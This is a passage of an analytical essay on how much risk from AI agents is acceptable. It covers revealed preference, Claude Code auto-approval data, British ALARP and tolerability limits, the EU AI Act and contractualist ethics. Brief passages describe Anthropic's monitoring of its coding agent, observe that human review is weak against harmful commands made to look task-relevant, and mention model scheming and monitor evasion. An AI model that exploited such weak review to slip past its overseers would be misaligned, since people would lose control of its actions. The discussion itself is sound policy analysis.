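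Participants in both surveys also rated nine other features of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills many at once. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the variation in these ratings. In 1978 these dimensions helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, so a limit that depends on benefit alone omits things people care about. Agents are new and their users can't fully control them, which might lower the risk people would accept, but neither survey included agents.

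### When putting up with a risk is not accepting it

People may not know how large a risk is. Cole and Withey's *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981) reviews experiments in which participants compared causes of death. Participants could reliably pick the more common of two causes only when it was more than twice as common as the other, and they tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. People choose based on the risk they perceive, which can differ from the actual risk shown in accident records. Someone who takes a job believing that its yearly chance of death is one in 10,000, when it is actually one in 2,000, has not accepted the higher risk.

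People may also have no practical alternative to using a risky technology. Cole and Withey question what it means to ask how much someone would pay for car travel or electricity in a society built around both. They say an element of "implied coercion" shapes the answers. An office worker is in a similar position if her employer has moved all its records into a system run by an agent. Her continued use of the system is weak evidence that she finds the risk acceptable.

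Some people have no say in the risks they face. A family living beside a chemical plant may have welcomed it for the jobs, fought it at a public hearing and lost, or never heard about the hazard. The accident statistics would be the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether the family accepted the risk.

*Note on Starr's analysis*, an undated single page by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, also objects to the logic. Lederberg wrote that an activity's value to someone should equal the money it costs them plus the value they attach to the risk, and he saw no evident reason for the general link Starr seemed to assume between the two. He added that for some people the thrill comes from the risk itself. He also asked how broadly to define an activity, for instance whether to count all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. An average for "AI agents" raises the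 same problem, since it would combine agents that tidy spreadsheets with agents that move money.

Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably reply to the surveys that choosing a ski resort or turning down a dangerous job means giving something up, while answering a researcher's question does not. The people who rated risks in 2013, for example, said skiing should be roughly 12 times safer without having to sacrifice anything for that safety. Otway and Cohen criticize revealed preference but count its use of choices that involve real sacrifices as its obvious advantage.

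A more careful defence also limits when choices count as evidence. *Safety at Any Price* (2002), an article in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, gives governments two grounds for regulating health and safety risks. Misinformation may keep people from making good trade-offs, or market decisions may leave out some of the risk, as when it falls on outsiders. This implies that officials should respect people's choices where neither problem arises. Limiting the defence to those cases answers the objection about information and partly answers the one about power, but a well-informed person can still lack alternatives.

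Critics who reject the method also weaken the welfare argument, because economists often derive the value of preventing a fatality from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death for an extra $1,000 a year, the implied value is $10 million. This inference assumes less than Starr's because it compares similar jobs with small differences in risk, and the worker who runs the risk also receives the money. It still fails if workers don't know the risk or can't find other work. Starr's comparison of miners, motorists and electricity customers is valid only if all the same conditions hold across a whole society.

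Cole and Withey drew a stronger conclusion, that it was premature to specify any threshold of socially acceptable risk. They argued that people usually decide about a proposed activity as a whole, including its benefits and less tangible aspects, rather than about its risk alone, and that nobody could say how much weight each consideration gets. A regulator who must decide about an agent next month cannot wait for research to settle those weights. Past choices can give her a starting figure, provided she checks who made them and what those people knew.

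### What users let coding agents do

Records of how people supervise agents are a new source of data on revealed preferences. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on auto-approval to stop these requests. Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week, or about 1,000 hours a year, so exposure is easy to measure in hours, as Starr did.

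The rest of his calculation is harder, because nobody has counted the harms per hour to go with those 1,000 hours, and the benefit depends on how it is measured. Suppose a subscription costs $2,000 a year and saves $20,000 worth of work. The benefit is ten times larger if measured by work saved instead of money spent, the same ratio as between the two figures for electricity. Under a cubic rule, the permitted risk would again be 1,000 times higher with the larger figure.

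The available data concern the permission people give agents rather than the risk they accept. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passed 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the same study.

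In text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily. The company adds that because manual approval is the default, some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. Some of the rise may also occur because people who distrust the agent tend to give it up early, which would make the users who reach 750 sessions more trusting on average even if no individual had changed.

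Users can auto-approve an agent's actions and still supervise it. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki. Instead of approving every step, they may be watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work well for a bug in a draft program, which the user can fix afterwards, but it works badly for an action that does its damage before anyone can react, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

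Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains similar evidence about the company's own staff, who presumably know more about Claude Code's faults than most customers do. Most internal users auto-approve the agent's code changes and simple commands, such as running tests. The agent usually has to show a person any command that is not on the user's list of permitted ones. Anthropic writes that this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thinks reviewers are probably not very cautious because the overwhelming majority of reviews find nothing malicious.

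Anthropic's staff have several other safeguards. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. For more than 90% of employees, a second AI model checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raises around 10,000 alerts a week, which other models filter and summarise, and a researcher reads the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts. An employee who auto-approves a change may be relying on all of these safeguards. If so, her choice shows what risk she accepts with them in place, and a small firm without them could not cite it as evidence that the same settings are acceptable there.

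### Convenience, habit or informed acceptance

If users were knowingly accepting the risk when they made these choices, they would have some idea of how often the agent makes harmful mistakes, and they would give it less freedom when more was at stake. Many Anthropic staff let routine edits through while less familiar commands still come up for review, which suggests they may be adjusting the agent's freedom to the stakes. But the tool does some of this sorting for them, so it is unclear how much reflects their own judgment. The published figures don't show how often users think the agent makes harmful mistakes.

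Convenience is the simplest explanation, because approval requests interrupt work and a single setting removes them. It can lead people to take risks that aren't worth taking once all the costs are counted. Suppose an employee sees 200 commands each working day, one in a million is malicious, and a malicious command would cost the company $1 million. Reading a command carefully takes ten seconds, which costs 28 cents if her time is worth $100 an hour. The expected loss without careful reading is $1 per command, so the company gains if careful reading catches more than 28% of the malicious ones. But the employee would spend over half an hour a day reading and could expect to see one malicious command every 20 years. She has good reason to skim, but her skimming doesn't show that the company would accept the risk.

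Habit is the explanation that best fits Anthropic's account of its reviewers. A long run of harmless commands is evidence that malicious ones are rare, so some loss of caution is reasonable. But it is much weaker evidence about a new model, a new task or an attacker who has just started trying. Someone who relaxed after 700 uneventful sessions may keep the same settings when the agent can access customer accounts, without deciding that this risk is worth taking.

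All three explanations predict that auto-approval will rise with experience, so researchers cannot use the rise alone to distinguish them, but they could use experiments. Anthropic could randomly assign new users different default settings. If most people kept their defaults, their settings would be weak evidence of the risk they accept. Anthropic could also insert harmless test commands that look malicious into ordinary sessions to see whether reviewers notice them. Finally, it could tell some users the agent's measured error rate. Users who had already taken that rate into account would have little reason to change their settings.

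People's choices are also harder to interpret if they judge useful things to be safer. Cole and Withey mention findings by Fischhoff's colleague Paul Slovic and others that people see less risk in things they consider more beneficial, although the 1978 survey found little relationship between the two. If this pattern holds for agents, an enthusiastic user who turns off approval sees the risk as small because the benefit is large, rather than weighing the benefit against a known risk.

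Opinion polls about AI cover a wider group than agent users and measure something different from their choices. A programmer can use an agent all day and still tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast. If she stopped using it, she would lose its benefits without slowing the industry, so her use isn't evidence that she approves of the pace. Her poll answer is also limited evidence, because she gives up nothing by answering and doesn't say how much benefit she would give up for slower development.

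Usage data also leave out everyone who is not a user. When a shopkeeper lets an agent work on his customer database without approving its actions, he accepts a risk to his business, but the customers whose details could leak have no say in the decision.

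## Benefits that count only between two limits: tolerability of risk and ALARP

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next safeguard would cost far more than the added safety is worth, and it treats some risks as too high to run at all. It does not try to infer how much risk the shopkeeper's customers would accept. Benefits matter only at certain points in this scheme.

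### From a coal mine to nuclear power

The duty goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible" and that cost should count for less as the risk grows. An employer may refuse a safeguard only if it can show that the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes the judgment in its guidance.

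The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made "so far as is reasonably practicable" part of every employer's general duties, a standard engineers call ALARP. The Act gave no figure for how much risk could remain. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE disagreed with the many experts who thought such figures were too difficult for the public, or that discussing them would only provoke objections. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), it wrote that the final judgment was for the people who have to bear the risk, not for experts alone.

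HSE adopted a rule that sets upper and lower limits on risk. Between these limits, the operator must reduce a risk to the lowest practicable level, taking into account the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general.

By then HSE saw the scheme as a mix of three simpler rules, each of which it thought inadequate alone. Giving everyone a right to a fixed level of protection can force regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring the best available technology would mean furniture factories had to be as clean as medicine factories.

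### The regions and their figures

| Region | Yearly chance of death for one person | Role of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Cannot justify the risk, with rare exceptions |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Can justify the risk if it is also ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Not needed, though employers must still take reasonably practicable precautions |

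The top figure for workers is close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The bottom figure is roughly the risk of dying in a gas explosion or fire at home. It is tiny compared with the average person's overall risk of death, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

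HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, accidents killed about 1 in 14,600 workers in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,400 in construction, so both industries were far below the limit. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore comes from ALARP. Bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so readily that HSE doubted any control would work in practice.

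HSE does allow emergency crews to exceed the ceiling briefly to save lives. British defence officials go further in ASEMS Online's *Risk Acceptance* (2022), which allows military need to justify exposing personnel to risks that would be intolerable in civilian operations, as long as someone senior enough makes the decision.

Tolerability and ALARP are separate tests, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now Britain's nuclear safety regulator, stresses in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. An operator may do everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk, or run a tiny risk and still breach its duty because it ignored a cheap improvement.

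### Accidents that kill many people

Engineers describe societal risk with an FN-curve, which shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people, for each value of *N*. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 100, then *F* is 1.1 in 1,000 for ten or more deaths, because both accidents count. For 50 or more deaths, *F* is 1 in 10,000.

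HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, so this plant meets the limit for accidents of that size. The limit comes from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. It rests on a single political decision, in which ministers judged that the risk from those sites was just tolerable after improvements.

Extending the limit to other numbers of deaths requires choosing a slope. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. Dutch guidelines have used a steeper slope that requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer, which would make the limit 1 in 500,000 a year.

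In the earlier example, ten million people rely on copies of one agent, and each year there is a one-in-ten-million chance that all the copies fail together and kill everyone who relies on them. Each person's risk is a tenth of the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But even on the gentler slope, the limit for ten million deaths would be one in a billion a year, and the agent's risk is a hundred times that. This calculation applies the method far outside its intended use, since HSE meant its figure only for major industrial installations and doubted that it would suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

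Agents also have no obvious equivalent of an installation. HSE counts everything one company controls on a site as a single activity. If regulators instead counted each customer's use of an agent separately, 1,000 customers could each have a 1-in-5,000 risk a year of killing 50 people, and we should expect such an accident about every five years.

### The price of the next safeguard

British inspectors seldom need to calculate whether a risk is ALARP. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, they can decide the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice. Good practice is a minimum, so if it includes fitting a guard to a machine, the machine must have one however briefly it runs. "Good" here means good enough to meet the legal duty, and ONR distinguishes good practice from best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires.

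Calculation matters more for new or very hazardous activities. The company divides the cost of a safeguard by the value of the harm it would prevent, and may leave the safeguard out if the result exceeds a disproportion factor. No court has fixed that factor. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public.

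HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year. Valuing each death at about £1.3 million (2003 prices) and each injury at less, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life at £9,283. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than ten times the benefit, so this one might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, that limit would be £9.3 million. For an AI agent, the probability of an accident could easily be uncertain by the same factor of 100.

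HSE does not consider whether a company can afford a safeguard, although this does matter under the risk bearing capacity approach. A company also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to defend a risk in the unacceptable region, or to reject good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

The bias towards safety is now in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that in 2011 Britain's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed asking only what is proportionate. Nail's law firm had submitted a substantively identical test to the taskforce. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of one, the chemical company would have to spend up to £9,300 instead of £93,000. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define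 "grossly disproportionate" in law while maintaining the level of protection.

The taskforce also wanted ministers to set the national standard for tolerable risk, according to the summary of its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The government asked an expert panel to clarify the terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the clarifications on risk definitions were over 90 days late by the end of September.

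### Where the activity's benefit comes in

HSE's chemical plant example does not include the value of the chemicals. The company compares the cost of removing the explosion risk with the deaths and injuries avoided, so the answer is the same whether the plant earns £1 million a year or £100 million. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for hazardous installations, likewise compares the net cost of further measures with their benefits. The net-benefit test differs from ALARP mainly in that it compares the value of the whole activity with its whole risk.

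The activity's benefit is also considered at two other points. The first is the decision whether to run a tolerable risk at all. HSE lists employment, cheaper production, convenience and supplies of electricity, food and water among the usual reasons for running one. Safety inspectors do not necessarily make this decision. ONR, for example, believes it has no legal authority to consider decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on".

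The government plans to change that by letting ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security. It argues that nuclear power has wide social benefits and that delay is harmful. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), two academic critics object that the government downplays safety risks and has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If they are right, ONR would be weighing an overstated benefit, because much of it would be available without the nuclear risk.

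Benefits also count when a safeguard makes the activity less productive, because the lost benefit is treated as a cost of the safeguard. HSE lets companies count continuing production losses, and ONR accepts lost profit, for example from shutting down a power station to fit new equipment. These losses are large for AI agents, because requiring human approval, narrowing permissions and postponing release all take away some of the autonomy that customers pay for.

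Suppose two agents would each cause $10 million of expected harm a year without safeguards. One earns its developer $100 million a year in profit and the other earns $1 billion. With a disproportion factor of ten, each developer must adopt any safeguard that costs no more than ten times the harm it prevents, regardless of the agent's profit.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Highest cost the developer must bear | Cost for the $100 million agent | Cost for the $1 billion agent |
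|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model checks the agent's actions | $4 million | $40 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| A person approves each payment (5% of profit lost) | $2 million | $20 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| The agent cannot open customer accounts (40% of profit lost) | $3 million | $30 million | $40 million | $400 million |

Both agents need the second model, because its cost does not depend on their profits. Only the less profitable agent needs human approval of payments, because restricting the more profitable one costs more. The less profitable agent is then left with $4 million of expected harm a year, and the other with $6 million.

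In general, if a safeguard removes a share *f* of the benefit *B* and prevents harm *H*, the developer may refuse it once *B* exceeds *DH*/*f*, where *D* is the disproportion factor. For the approval of payments, that threshold is $400 million. Non-release can also be treated as a safeguard. It removes all of *B* and prevents all the remaining harm *R*, so the developer may release the agent only if *R* is below *B*/*D*. This is the proportional rule again, but ten times stricter when *D* is 10. Under ALARP, the activity's benefit therefore affects the decision when a safeguard restricts what the agent does, but not when the safeguard has a fixed price. The upper limit on risk still applies.

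HSE's accounting rules limit which benefits count. A company may count only its own costs, so the developer's lost profit goes into the calculation but its customers' lost time does not. The developer's revenue is therefore the only one of the four kinds of benefit included. HSE also distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil left in the ground while engineers repair a platform is still there afterwards, so the company can count little more than interest on the delayed income. A developer that postpones an agent will make some of the sales later, but it will lose others permanently if the model is out of date by then.

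A developer might also object that a safeguard would drive its users to a rival's more dangerous agent. HSE considers a similar case, in which a railway's higher fares push some passengers into cars. It does not expect the railway to take the resulting road deaths into account, because the railway cannot control how people travel, but it thinks the government could properly do so.

The cost of reducing a risk also depends on timing. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where the risk of death exceeds 10 in a million a year, although its general limit for the public is ten times higher. Refusing permission for new houses costs less than altering existing ones. Similarly, withholding an agent's access to payments before launch costs less than removing it once customers have reorganised their work around it.

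The engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues developed a Dutch formula in which the limit on individual risk itself depends on benefit. The limit is *β* × 10⁻⁴ a year, where *β* depends on how freely people take the risk and how directly they gain from it. For a risk imposed on people who get no direct benefit, *β* is 0.01, which gives a limit of one in a million. For driving a car, *β* is 1, which gives a limit of 1 in 10,000, and for mountaineering it is higher still. Someone who chooses an agent and profits from it could therefore face 100 times the risk allowed for a stranger it might harm. The formula counts only benefits to the person at risk, so a billion dollars of gains to other people would not raise the stranger's limit.

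### ALARP in safety cases for AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers should adopt ALARP in their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Existing proposals mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they base their safety cases on decisions they made throughout the design.

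Under their approach, a developer would identify hazards, eliminate those it could, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. Their example is a model that has learned information relevant to chemical or biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all of that knowledge, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds further training because the first step is imperfect. It may stop once the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

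They write that a developer might deploy the system regardless once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. Under the British scheme, the developer would also have to show that the remaining risk was below the upper limit, but frontier AI has no agreed upper limit. Without one, a very dangerous agent could pass the ALARP test simply because nobody had found an affordable way to make it safer.

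ALARP also relies on established good practice, which AI mostly lacks. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI has no settled standards for developers to derive safety requirements from. If regulators treated whatever the leading developers now do as good practice, the minimum standard could be very low. But British regulators already deal with novel hazards. In such cases, ONR regards good practice as only a starting point and expects the operator to set out its options, beginning with the safest, and justify its choice from first principles. Some practices carry over from other fields, such as having a second person approve large payments and giving software only the permissions it needs. These would set a minimum standard for dealing with ordinary frauds and errors, but they offer little guidance on a model that deliberately evades its monitors.

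Very large harms cause a different problem. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but taken literally, ALARP makes it worse. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it less likely is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost is ever grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

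Giving the catastrophe a finite value avoids this. At $10 million per statistical death, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. Lowering the yearly chance of that outcome by one in a billion is worth $80 million a year, and with a factor of ten the developer should spend up to $800 million. But this result depends on a change in probability far too small for any test to detect. A regulator could instead cap the probability of catastrophe directly and use ALARP for lesser harms. HSE accepts that some consequences may be too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

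ALARP requires an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents, which developers often don't know. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold fall in tests need not mean a tenfold fall in harm, and the benefit would be smaller if the model behaved worse in real use.

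When a safeguard's benefit is uncertain, HSE puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to refuse it. Suppose a monitor costs $5 million a year and would prevent between 10% and 90% of $1 million in expected harm. With a disproportion factor of ten, it justifies spending between $1 million and $9 million. The developer should fit the monitor because it cannot show that the cost is grossly disproportionate across the whole range. This is suitably cautious for one safeguard, but applying the same rule to dozens could burden an agent with measures that do nothing. It may be better to pay first for a trial that narrows the range.

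Such trials are most informative for systems with one narrow job. A company that uses machine learning to find cracks in X-rays of welds can cut some welds open, count the cracks that the software missed, and compare the result with the error rate of its human inspectors. It can then estimate whether more testing would be worth the cost. A general-purpose agent has no fixed task, and its rarest failures may matter most.

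### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on acceptable risk without defining it. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole. They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible".

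That wording could be much stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. The judges in *Edwards* rejected physical possibility as the standard because it ignores cost. Requiring an agent to wait for human approval at every step, for example, is technically feasible but would remove much of the point of having one. The Act also asks providers to strike an "appropriate balance" when implementing their measures, which leaves some room for a less literal reading.

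Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised an earlier draft on similar grounds in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They considered the European Commission's proposal to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, and they used negligence law and the rules for medical devices to explain what reasonableness would involve. In negligence cases, courts commonly consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, the burden of precautions, and sometimes the social value of the activity. A reasonableness test could therefore count an activity's benefits both as a reason for running the risk and as something lost by restricting it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected,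 because deciding what is acceptable involves value judgments. In the final Act, the clause on residual risk kept the word "acceptable" but not the reference to reasonableness.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signatories define their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, using tiers based largely on capabilities. They must allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical ceiling like HSE's or a rate at which benefit can justify risk. One developer could therefore adopt ALARP beneath a fixed limit while another accepted more risk from its more useful agents.

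## The case for limits that no benefit can raise

A fixed limit would hold both developers to the same maximum risk, however useful their agents were. The British upper limit works this way, but HSE based it largely on risks people already ran, which doesn't explain why a large enough benefit should never override it. Defenders of fixed limits say that they are fairer to the person harmed, that catastrophes can't be undone, and that a developer can easily argue its way past a flexible rule.

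### Small gains to many against a grave loss to one

Suppose an agent saves 100 million people one minute each and causes one death. If each minute is worth 20 cents and preventing a statistical death is worth $10 million, the benefit is twice the harm, so the agent passes the net-benefit test. Many people would say that no number of saved minutes could justify the death.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, supports limits on risk that no benefit can raise. According to the summary in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them together. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's example of two people with toothache in the same room, where nobody feels twice the pain. If an agent saves each user at most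 a minute but causes one person's death, hers is the strongest complaint, whether the agent has a hundred users or a hundred million.

But every activity carries some risk. Any widely used agent will probably contribute to a death eventually, as lorries and ladders do. If one foreseeable death ruled out every activity that benefits each person only modestly, we would have to give up most parcel deliveries. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma for contractualists. Those who judge by actual outcomes can hardly justify most public policy, while those who judge by expected outcomes may end up with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

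### Judging a risk before or after the harm

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) judges risks by what each person can expect beforehand. In an example that Rüger recounts, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each is left with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
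- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely, but doctors know in advance which 1,000 will die.

If we judge by outcomes, Vaccine 1 is best, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks Vaccine 2 is better. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), where life with a paralysed leg rates 8, Vaccine 1 gives a child 8 for certain and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to every child, so we could justify the choice to each of them, even though about 1,000 will die. We could not justify Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 known victims.

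Frick's version would permit the time-saving agent if its users shared the risk equally. Each would face a 1-in-100-million chance of death, valued at 10 cents at $10 million per death, and gain time worth 20 cents. But if the whole risk fell on 100 identifiable people, each with a 1-in-100 chance of death, their complaints would be far stronger than anyone's complaint about a lost minute, even though the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Frick's version therefore supports a limit on each person's risk that does not rise with the number of people who benefit. The limit can still rise with the amount each person gains, because a patient who will die without the agent also has a strong complaint.

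Rüger thinks Frick gives too much weight to ignorance. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong, and makes you choose where he shoots. If he fires at the weak box, the person inside dies. If he fires at the strong boxes, flying glass disfigures the 25 people inside, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a better expected outcome when the villain fires at the weak box (9.62 against 9.52), so under Frick's view that person dies, even though only your knowledge has changed. With 15 strong boxes instead of 25, the same calculation would favor saving the person in the weak one, so the number of people facing a minor injury decides whether somebody dies, which is what contractualists set out to avoid.

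The case matters for agents because developers seldom know whom an agent will harm. On Frick's view, they may be able to justify releasing an agent that they could not justify releasing if they knew who the victims would be. Frick accepts a similar result for a vaccine when identifying the victims would be very expensive, but that would not excuse a developer for skipping a cheap test.

Frick also admits that his theory needs other principles to supplement it. If a rescue would save one trapped miner but use up money that could prevent about 20 later deaths among 1,000 miners, his theory favours the rescue, and he thinks that goes too far. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but has since changed his position, crediting Frick. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk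 of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm to a few. The objection to trading a known person's life for trivial gains still stands despite this dispute, but most people killed by agents would be people nobody could have named in advance.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from everyone's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Because social life would otherwise be impossible, Hansson allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Two drivers endanger each other, for example, but both get to travel. A large total benefit cannot justify the risk to someone who gets nothing from the arrangement. A developer could stretch this condition by saying that everyone gains from a richer society. To have any force, it must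 require a benefit that we can trace to the person at risk, and the gains from agents are often shared unequally.

### Losses that later gains cannot repay

A society cannot recover from destroying itself the way a company can recover from a year of losses. Suppose that each year a technology has a 90% chance of raising a society's wealth by 50% and a 10% chance of destroying the society. Expected wealth grows by 35% a year and reaches about 400 times its starting level after 20 years, but by then the society has only a 12% chance of still existing. A rule that compares each year's gain with that year's deaths leaves out the risk of losing all later gains.

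An economist can fairly reply that the analyst should add the lost future to the harm, but the result then depends on what that future is worth, which nobody knows. In Bostrom's model, counting the survival of civilisation instead of the lives of people now alive cut the acceptable risk by a factor of about twenty. With a cap on the probability of catastrophe, analysts don't have to settle that value for every new system.

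The cap cannot be zero, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of catastrophe. It also needs a time span. A society that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction every year has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a millennium.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

Society survives most large accidents, and experts disagree about whether 100 deaths at once are worse than 100 separate deaths. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares several yearly risks faced by a group of 1,000 people. Each has an expected toll of one death, but the chance of a large accident varies widely.

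| Risk | How people die | Chance of ten or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each person has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of death | About 1 in 10 million |
| B | There is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 chance of death | About 1 in 20 |
| C | There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 1 in 1,000 |
| D | Two people each have a 1-in-2 chance of death, and the rest have none | None |

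The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi want officials to treat such risks alike and save as many lives as the money allows. Suppose $100 million could either remove Risk C, saving one expected life, or make roads safer, saving ten. Removing Risk C would save nine fewer lives, and critics say that choice values people who die together more than people who die alone.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney objected that wanting to avoid disasters conflicts with wanting to share risks fairly. Most people would prefer A to D because A is fairer, even though A could kill many people and D can kill at most two. But someone who prefers A to C seems to want to avoid large death tolls. Under expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the average value of their outcomes, nobody can consistently hold both preferences if only the number of deaths matters.

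Linnerooth-Bayer replies that people also care about how deaths come about. In A, each person's fate is separate and may depend partly on their own actions, while in C one event decides everyone's fate. Expected utility theory leaves no room for that concern, but many people keep it even after being shown the inconsistency, and she doubts that the theory is the right test of rationality. She adds that in other areas of policy, nobody asks governments to spend all their money on extending lives.

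Her distinction applies to agents because copies of one model can fail together, so their users have no separate control over what happens. But disliking shared disasters is only a reason to give them more weight, and a large enough benefit could still outweigh them unless regulators also cap the probability of the worst accidents.

A legal case from New York City shows how hard it is to limit risk without setting a minimum probability. In 1981, the US Department of Transportation overrode the city's ban on large shipments of radioactive material by road. A study estimated that the most lethal credible accident would cause five early deaths and 1,800 later cancer deaths, with odds of around one in a million. It left out sabotage, which another report crudely estimated could cause up to a million cancer deaths. A district judge sided with the city, holding that some consequences are so grave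 that their "mere credibility" makes them significant. An appeals court reversed his decision. The judge's standard had no minimum probability, so it could block almost anything, but the department relied on an estimate that excluded one of the worst possibilities.

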